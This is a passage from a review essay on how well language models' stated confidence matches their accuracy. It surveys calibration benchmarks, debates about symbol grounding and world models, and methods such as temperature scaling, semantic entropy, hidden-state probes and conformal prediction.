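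The second term makes it hard to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. A perfectly calibrated model that is 99% confident on easy questions scores 0.01, and one that is 60% confident on hard questions scores 0.24. A low score can therefore reflect easy questions or high accuracy as well as good calibration.

### Ranking ability

The model's forecasts did contain some information, since it solved 37.5% of the problems it put at 80–89% and only 4.8% of those it put below 60%. AUROC measures how well they separate successes from failures:

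$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{solved}} > p_{\text{unsolved}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{solved}} = p_{\text{unsolved}})$$

Nine solved and 78 unsolved problems make 702 pairs. The solved problem had the higher forecast in about 501 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.714.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing every forecast by six would reduce the ECE from 0.513 to about 0.065 and leave the AUROC at 0.714, though nobody could have known in advance to use that divisor. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that a forecast of 80% is believable.

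The ranking can still help someone choose which problems to work on. The model gave 17 problems a chance of at least 75% and solved four of them, whereas a random selection of 17 would have included about 1.8 of the solved problems. But Khaitan and colleagues did not report how much effort went into each problem. If more effort went into the problems the model rated highly, that accounts for some of its apparent ranking ability.

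### What the conjecture study leaves open

The main limitation is that the model chose the problems, and chose only ones it thought it could probably solve. This selection can make a forecaster look overconfident even if its estimates are correct on average. If some estimates are too high and others too low, selecting those above 50% picks out many of the ones that are too high. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still pass, because it would solve about 70% of the problems it gave a 70% chance. The study shows that the model's high forecasts were much too high, but not whether the model also overrates its chances on problems it considers hopeless.

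The selection may also have lowered the AUROC, because a list that included famous conjectures far too hard for the model to solve would have provided many easy comparisons.

Nine successes is a small sample, and they were not independent. Two came from one argument and three from another, so the model had about six separate ideas that worked. Eight of the nine were on the little-known half of the list. The only success on the better-known half had a forecast of 50%, the lowest allowed, so the forecasts were no help on that half. The event being forecast was also somewhat vague, because the model's chance of success depended on how long it would be allowed to work.

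The exclusions made little difference. On all 100 conjectures, the ECE was 0.494 and the AUROC 0.709. Khaitan and colleagues also report that high forecasts often went wrong because the model found a promising reduction of the problem to a simpler one and treated this as nearly a proof. For example, it gave one conjecture about minimal surfaces a 90% chance, then reduced it to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

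### Multiple-choice questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions were of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recall of particular words in well-known books, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence each time.

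Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% every time gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103. Five of the fifteen models did worse than this baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Its stated confidence was either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer, and many of its high-confidence answers were wrong.

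Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation, so newer models were not always better.

On the unanswerable questions, the better models usually gave a confidence of 25%, but they were right considerably more often than that. The wrong options may have been less plausible than intended, and the models' stated confidence evidently didn't reflect whatever helped them choose correctly. This underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence in most uses.

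### Hard tasks and easy tasks

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released up to 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% right, but the gap varied widely between tasks. The models were overconfident on logic problems from an American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

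Those tasks differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test that varied difficulty alone. They gave models a person's sex and age and asked for a predicted age at death, along with the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability for any prediction. When predictions had to be within one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, and the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, the average stated probability was 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

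The models' confidence fell on harder questions, but by less than their accuracy did. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

The life-table test also shows differences between models unusually clearly, because nobody can predict a stranger's death precisely. Even the best possible predictions would have been right only 56.8% of the time. Ten of the 11 models were right between 53% and 54.5% of the time, but their average confidence ranged from 49.8% to 79.8%. For every 10-point drop in the best achievable success rate, overconfidence rose by 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the others. For Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, it rose by 10 points, which means that its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

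Models also misjudge tasks they have not yet started. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three open models on terminal tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a program by typing commands. Each model read a task's description and estimated its chance of success before starting. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier of two benchmarks and by 15 on the harder one. On the same two benchmarks, respectively, Tmax-9B was overconfident by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. These two models have only about nine billion parameters each. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models.

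All three models' forecasts were lower on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell slightly more. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Both forecasts could reflect how hard the task looked in general and give too little weight to the abilities of the model attempting it.

### Confidence that carries no information

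When Lee had models match handwritten answers to their writers, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was accurate on average. But the model was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so its confidence was about as informative as Dawid's constant forecast.

Across the four versions of the matching task, only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was weak (0.12). For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, the correlation was close to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, it was between −0.14 and −0.27, so these models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Having a human check only their least confident answers would have been a poor way to find their errors.

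Claude Fable 5 was also the most accurate. When it had no information about where the texts came from, it got 94% of the matches right but stated only 67% confidence, so it was underconfident by 27 points.

These correlations don't show that confidence is generally useless in the other five models, because Lee's thousands of answers all concerned the same three texts. The teenager's text was unusually formal, and a model that confidently took it for an adult's would repeat that error across sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts helped predict which conjectures it would solve, so the usefulness of confidence can vary by task even among closely related models.

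### Knowing when not to answer

Another approach is to check whether a model answers at all. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions on business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. Models answer in their own words, without tools such as web search.

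The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, deducting one point for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. A well-calibrated model would therefore maximise its net score by answering whenever it was more than 50% confident.

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with 79% right answers and a net score of 67. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Fable 5.2's two figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions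 wrongly and didn't get 21% right, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, at 4%.

The hallucination rate can mislead when read alone. A model that answered every question and got 99% right would have a rate of 100%, because all of its failures would be wrong answers rather than refusals to answer. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has a rate of only 8%, presumably because it declines most questions.

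When Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out to a net score of about −10. A later revision of the test can't explain the rise to 67, because it removed some questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores. Much of the improvement comes from greater knowledge, since the share of right answers doubled from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 while the hallucination rate fell only from 81% to about 57%.

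This benchmark doesn't measure how confident models are, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from guessing despite doubt.

### Different ways of asking

Most recent tests rely on stated confidence, partly because users of commercial models often can't see the computed probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, was an early study of models' knowledge of their own limits. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can state well-calibrated confidence with appropriate prompting. Khaitan and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found stated confidence tends to be well above accuracy.

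Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with computed probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The two had similar calibration errors, though stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated, and the computed probabilities tended to be higher.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed probabilities, because the models wrote out their reasoning first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was shaky. The computed probability then mainly measures how likely the model is to repeat the answer it has just stated. A fairer test would use answers given without reasoning, or compare many separate attempts, as Nakkiran and colleagues did.

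When models state their confidence, they tend to use round numbers, as people do. In the life-table test, 91.4% of the figures from models without reasoning training were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of the computed probabilities were multiples of 5%. Stated confidence can also depend on how a model interprets its instructions and on details that should be irrelevant, such as whether an answer appears to be the model's own.

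Asking models for more detail doesn't necessarily improve their calibration. In one version of the author-age test, Lee had models divide 100% among the three possible writers of each text. DeepSeek V4 still made errors, giving the true writer an average of 25.0%, less than the 33.3% it would have given by treating all three as equally likely. Claude Fable 5 was still underconfident. Its first choice was right 99% of the time, but it gave the true writer only 58.8% on average.

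### How people compare

People are also overconfident on general questions and show the same hard-easy effect, according to a 1977 study by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. Michael and colleagues, who cite it, think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Making a question harder lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as people notice the difficulty. The same explanation could apply to language models, even though their confidence comes from a different process. (Some of the models' overconfidence has other causes, including training on rewards.)

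Few studies give people and models the same questions. ConfidenceBench included one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored better by only 0.002. With one person and 200 questions, that difference is too small to separate the models from the volunteer.

Although Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer tied, Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer got 70.5%. The volunteer made up the difference because their confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. If each had stated their own overall percentage as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying their confidence from question to question improved Gemini's score by 0.040 and the volunteer's by 0.103. (The paper's figures for the four kinds of question imply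 that the volunteer got only 66% right, which would make the volunteer's improvement even larger.)

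## Whether the lack of perception explains the errors

The volunteer in ConfidenceBench answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro but was better at judging which answers were right. One explanation for such differences is that people perceive the world, while language models only process text about it. This explanation combines three independent claims: that models have no sensory contact with the world, that they get no correction from the world when they are wrong, and that they can't represent whether a statement is true.

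### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make all three claims. They divide human judgement into seven stages, match each with something a language model does, and find what they call an epistemological fault line at every stage:

| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from their senses and a social situation | Start from text |
| Parsing | Divide a scene into objects, people and intentions | Divide text into tokens |
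| Experience | Remember events and intuitively understand objects and minds | Store statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Have something at stake and answer for their judgements | Predict tokens with nothing at stake |

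One example is a transcript containing the words "say that again and see what happens". Anyone in the room would hear the threat in the speaker's voice, but a model has only the words and may treat them as neutral. The model is missing evidence, but a person reading the transcript would be missing it too.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make a more ambitious argument, in which they describe text generation as a random walk on a graph where each step picks the next token. Common phrases form dense regions of the graph, where the walk tends to stay. The model draws true and false continuations from the same distribution, so they conclude that nothing inside it separates the true from the false. On their view, an answer is true only when the probabilities happen to match the facts or when something outside the model, such as a database, constrains them, and larger models have the same problem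 even though they estimate the probabilities better. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues similarly that token prediction is enough to explain what these models do, so there is no need to credit them with understanding.

Any program that writes one token at a time can be described as a random walk from token to token. After "17 × 23 =", a calculator gives "3" a probability of 100%, then "9", then "1". The step that picks each token doesn't check whether the answer is right, but the answer is always right because the computation that sets the probabilities does the arithmetic. Describing a language model as a random walk therefore doesn't settle whether its computation tracks the truth in a comparable way, which is an empirical question.

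There is also behavioural evidence for the fault lines. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a study by Loru and colleagues (2025) in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The people and the models often agreed in their final ratings. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to stay confident, even when told that the evidence was uncertain. But people and models did the task under identical conditions, so if perception helped the people, it must have helped through what they had learned earlier in life.

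### The symbol-grounding problem

The philosophical version of the argument comes from Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things they stand for. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, but a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

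Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, restate the problem by comparing two routes from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult texts and can also experience the world directly. The model's route runs through tokens, training data and parameters to an output, which a person then interprets, and no step on it is an experience of the world. For a person in situation *h*, let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ the claims that a reader takes from the model's output. The model is hallucinating if

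$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \nsubseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

which means that at least one of its claims is missing from the human set. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" would be such a claim. The definition is about support rather than truth. Floridi and colleagues also count it as a failure when a payments company's customer-service chatbot correctly answers a programming question, because the texts it is supposed to rely on don't cover programming.

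Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. The people who wrote the training text had already connected words to things, by seeing and handling them and by having to justify what they said to others. The model relies on patterns in that text. When those patterns don't cover a question, the model has no independent way to check its answer, so they regard hallucination as a permanent feature of the design. They think that adding cameras, search engines or robot bodies doesn't help, because these only supply more representations.

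A text-only model clearly can't go and look at the Eiffel Tower, but the argument is less convincing when extended to cameras and robots. The retina also supplies only signals, which the brain interprets with the help of expectation, so Floridi and colleagues have to explain why processing signals cuts a robot off from the world but not a person. Their explanation is that people have experiences. That may matter for what words mean, but it does little to explain errors, since by their account even a robot that never made a mistake would be ungrounded. They accept that philosophers disagree about whether a future machine with much richer senses could be grounded.

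Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a text-only model can already be grounded. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, which connect a representation to sensations and movements, other representations, a shared conversation, a database, or the thing it is about. Only the last, which they call referential grounding, answers Harnad's question. An internal state has referential grounding when it carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and when evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.

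In a blog post on the version they published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a language model could meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people who live in it wrote the text. The model's link to the world is indirect, as is most people's link to quarks and ancient cities. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy then selects the internal states that help the model give true answers.

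They also argue that sensory data isn't enough. Suppose implants recorded everything that millions of people saw, heard and did, and engineers trained a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its representations of words would be closely tied to sights, sounds and movements. But it would learn only from recordings, as a language model learns only from text, and would never interact with the world itself.

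One reader replied to the post that engineers also tune a simple machine's controller until its internal states produce the right behaviour, and few people would say those states mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept part of this, because they claim only that models have states that represent the world, and explicitly leave open whether models understand anything. Cojocariu (2026) rejects the whole approach in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, arguing that grounding is something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them.

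Neither side's position implies much about how often a model should be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only a state that represents something can misrepresent it, as when a neuron that detects edges fires although there is no edge. Grounding does not rule out error, since a person looking at a hollow mask has full perceptual grounding and still sees a protruding face.

### Internal models of the world

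Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that language models don't form models of the world. Researchers have tested a small version of this claim with the board game Othello, in which each move can flip many of the opponent's pieces. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained to continue lists of moves such as "A4, E6, B3". Its training data didn't include the rules or the state of the board.

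According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), up to 99.99% of the model's moves were legal. To test whether it had memorised sequences of moves, the researchers retrained it with a quarter of the possible games removed. On ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, so memorisation can't explain its success.

They then trained probes on its internal activity and used them to identify which squares were occupied and by whom. Simple linear probes did poorly at first. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that later researchers found the reason: the network records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes worked well once they were trained to detect this distinction.

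A probe can find information that a network never uses, so researchers also changed the stored board. They shifted the internal activity for an empty square in the direction that represents "the current player's piece". The network's predicted moves changed too, which shows that the stored board helps determine them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to hearing something call out legal moves for a game you are playing, then discovering that it has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models and found that all of them had learned the board's layout, with very similar internal features.

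The Othello result refutes the claim that predicting the next token can't produce a model of anything beyond the tokens. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board and the training games contain no false statements. Ordinary text omits most facts about the world and contains some false statements.

The evidence from ordinary text is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study in which Liétard and colleagues predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' internal representations with better than chance accuracy. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In a 2022 study, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical codes, and it then produced good codes for names it had not been shown. In 2023, Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 models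 trained only on text with 14 trained on images and found that their representations had a partly matching structure. The broader Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow.

Even if that is true, it would prevent only some errors. A good internal map could help a model work out which of two cities is farther north when no text gives the answer, but it can't supply a fact that follows no pattern, such as Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday.

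### Signals that an answer is wrong

Several findings contradict the claim that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. Base models' probabilities roughly match how often they are right, and invented answers tend to lie closer to the boundary with alternative answers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, mention that disagreement between repeated answers and certain patterns in the hidden states can also precede an error. They caution that such signals vary with the model and the task and are not yet a dependable test.

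Rosenbacke and colleagues nevertheless agree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models don't monitor themselves. They think the signals may exist, but that no part of the model interprets them. That also seems too strong. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features that made it decline to answer by default and others that suppressed them for familiar names, which is at least a crude form of monitoring.

It is less clear what these signals track. In Haiku, they apparently tracked familiarity, and a myth that thousands of websites repeat would also be familiar. So the evidence shows that models have internal information about whether they are likely to be right, but not that they represent truth. People's access to such information is also imperfect, as their confidence ratings in perceptual experiments show.

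### Whether networks err as people do

If sensory input were the missing ingredient, networks that receive images should make roughly the mistakes that people make. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, review the evidence for image classifiers up to 2021. Their main measure is error consistency, which shows whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracy alone would predict:

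$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two people each get 80% of the pictures right. By chance, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 68%. If they match on 84%, their error consistency is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

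Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual pictures. Networks trained on at least 14 million images were nearly as accurate as people overall, and two were more accurate. But even the best networks' error consistency with people was only about half that between two people. In the example above, a network and a person would match on 76% of the pictures, compared with 84% for two people. More training data nearly closed the gap in accuracy, but networks and people still differed substantially in which pictures they found hard.

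One reason is that networks and people use different features. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, people almost always answered "cat", while standard networks mostly classified it by texture. Networks are also worse than people at recognising objects from odd angles. In one study, most networks scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary photos but below 20% on views chosen to be difficult for them, although people recognised the examples easily.

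People's ability to look again can't explain these differences. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, so people had a single glance. Years of moving around and handling objects may have taught people to rely on shape. But some networks trained on images with captions, or on adversarial examples, also relied more on shape than earlier networks did, even though they had no body. These networks still relied on texture much more than people do.

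Similar errors would not have proved that networks see as people do. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues point out in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, although the two work differently. A failure to match human errors is therefore stronger evidence about the mechanism than a match would be. Bowers and colleagues accept that deep networks are the best available predictors of human errors and brain signals on standard sets of pictures. But the networks reproduce almost none of the results of psychology experiments that change one feature at a time to test how people recognise objects.

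### What images, tools and feedback change

If a lack of evidence caused an error, supplying the evidence should remove it. This works for some errors. A model that invents a licence plate when the photo is missing can read the real one once it has the photo, and a model that invents a birthday can find the real one with a search engine if some page gives it. Being able to see would not have helped with the birthday, since a person who had never read it would not know it either. But that person would probably say so, and the way language models are graded offers a more direct explanation of why they guess than the lack of perception does.

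Other errors occur even when the evidence is present. Vision-language models miscounted the legs in pictures of five-legged animals, although probes suggest that at least one model had encoded the extra leg. In the altered medical cases, models still erred when the decisive symptom was in the text. These failures come from how models use evidence, so better senses probably wouldn't fix them.

Mathematics allows the opposite test, because a proof needs no sensory evidence and a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the model made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification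 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed his own checks, including one with a separately written checking program.

Senses don't protect mathematicians from confident errors. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. The proof checker Lean rejects an invalid step no matter how sure the person or model that wrote it is. A model that writes in Lean can therefore discover a mistake immediately and try something else.

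Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who wrote before this proof appeared, argue that solving open problems doesn't change their assessment. They were discussing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and they attribute the solutions to fast searching and recombining of known techniques. Some of those problems had stayed open because few people had tried them, which isn't true of the Riemann hypothesis. Their broader point that a correct result doesn't show how it was produced still applies, and Alpöge's part in the work makes it harder to say what the model could have done alone.

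Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and the community used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. This case fits Floridi and colleagues' view that people connect a model's output to what it is about, but not their view that models are reliable only where they can borrow from human text, unless borrowing includes whatever can be deduced from that text.

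Feedback doesn't automatically make a model's confidence more accurate. Rewarding a model for right answers is a way of correcting it through consequences, but it can make the model overconfident. The people who reached for a hidden target with a misleading device had more useful feedback, because they saw how far off the device was each time. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links perception and action to success. Comparing the calibration of such models before and after that training would test the sensory explanation more directly than the philosophical arguments can.

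When GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra attempted open conjectures, a computer checked its proofs, which were correct. Nothing checked its forecasts before it gave them, and they were much too high. The model had no more sensory contact with the world when it wrote the proofs than when it made the forecasts, so the two tasks differed in feedback but not in perception.

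## Methods for correcting confidence and for declining to answer

Lean can reject a wrong step in a proof, but most questions have no such checker. For these, developers can try to make a model's confidence more accurate, so that the model or the software around it can decline to answer when confidence is low.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction leaves the model as it is and rescales its logits. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_k$ by the same number *T*, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

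$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a photo gets logits of 4 for shirt and 0 for T-shirt, which softmax turns into 98% and 2%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 makes them 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. The answer is still "shirt", because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest.

To find the temperature, engineers run the model on labelled examples kept out of training and choose the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy. If the clothing model gave all its answers 98% confidence and 88% of them were right, they would arrive at a temperature of 2. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this method cut one network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% on photos in a hundred categories. Finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. A more flexible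 correction with about 10,000 parameters raised the error to 25.5%, because it fitted the quirks of the 5,000 photos used for tuning.

A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because a temperature that helps with the hard questions makes the easy ones worse. When there are only two possible answers, every temperature leaves the photos in the same order of confidence, so the method doesn't improve ranking ability. Guo and colleagues also assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the tuning examples. Badly distorted photos break this assumption, so temperatures tuned on clean photos worked poorly on them.

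### Ensembles and repeated answers

An ensemble lowers confidence where its members disagree, which is why it improved calibration on distorted photos. But ten image classifiers take ten times as much computing to train and run as one. With language models, asking several existing models the same question and taking a vote requires less computing than training several new ones.

Voting fails when the models share their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because the vote included weaker models and finding the best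 one requires labelled questions. Still, adding more models of the same kind would not have helped much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer, so improving the individual models may make a vote less informative.

Another option is to ask one model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known version. Like Nakkiran and colleagues' method, it groups repeated answers by meaning. A second program puts two of the model's ten answers in the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups:

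$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning *c*. If all ten answers give the same birthday, the semantic entropy is zero. If they split five, three and two among three dates, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. (The standard version weights each answer by its computed probability, but simple counting worked about as well.)

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.69, because it counted differences in wording as uncertainty. The method needs no labelled examples and no access to the model's internals. To check longer texts, in this case biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer those questions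 again. The step that groups answers by meaning can go wrong, as when it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a service began.

### Errors that every sample shares

Semantic entropy detects answers that are wrong and arbitrary, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected such errors by sampling 15 further answers to each question a model got wrong and keeping the cases where all of them agreed with the original. On these, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores are nearly inevitable because the errors were selected for their consistency. More importantly, varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while repeated ones stayed about as common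 or increased slightly. Checking for agreement may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the same two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and in these experiments the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting achieved about the same share of the possible improvement with or without reasoning.

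One proposed remedy is to fine-tune models to vary their answers more. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) tried this, and found that a small Llama model gave the same output ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations. A second model may help too. Of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on Colombian law, because Tan and colleagues used questions with open answers, which allow many different errors, and counted only errors that the second model also repeated every time.

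### Reading confidence from inside the model

Researchers can also use probes to look for signs of error that don't appear in the answers. They train a confidence probe on a model's hidden states as it finishes its answers, with each answer labelled right or wrong. The probe then estimates the probability that a new answer is right, with almost no extra computation.

On the repeated errors, Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86, far better than semantic entropy. When they trained a probe on trivia and tested it on science questions, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. Adding a second probe, which read another model's hidden states as it processed the same answer, raised it to between 0.79 and 0.88. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar advantage on questions about common misconceptions, where probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92 and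 semantic entropy scored 0.58.

In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, however, a probe trained on the last hidden state did worse than semantic entropy, averaging 0.69, and worse still when its training questions came from a different dataset. Their test included all kinds of error, many of which varied between samples, so probes and semantic entropy seem to suit different kinds of mistakes.

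The probabilities of the tokens a model didn't choose give some indication of whether its answer is right, and using them requires no training. Huang and colleagues looked only at answers with at least 95% confidence and measured how the remaining probability was spread over other tokens. This measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for a Qwen model, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for agreement among repeated answers.

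### Conformal prediction

The methods so far attach a score to one answer. Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers instead. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, define the aim: a 90% prediction set should contain the truth with a probability of at least 90%. With 99 labelled cases that the model did not see in training, the procedure is:

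1. For each case, subtract the probability the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
3. For a new case, compute the same score for every possible answer, and include each answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A photo with 80% for shirt and 20% for T-shirt gets the set {shirt}, and one with 60% and 40% gets both.

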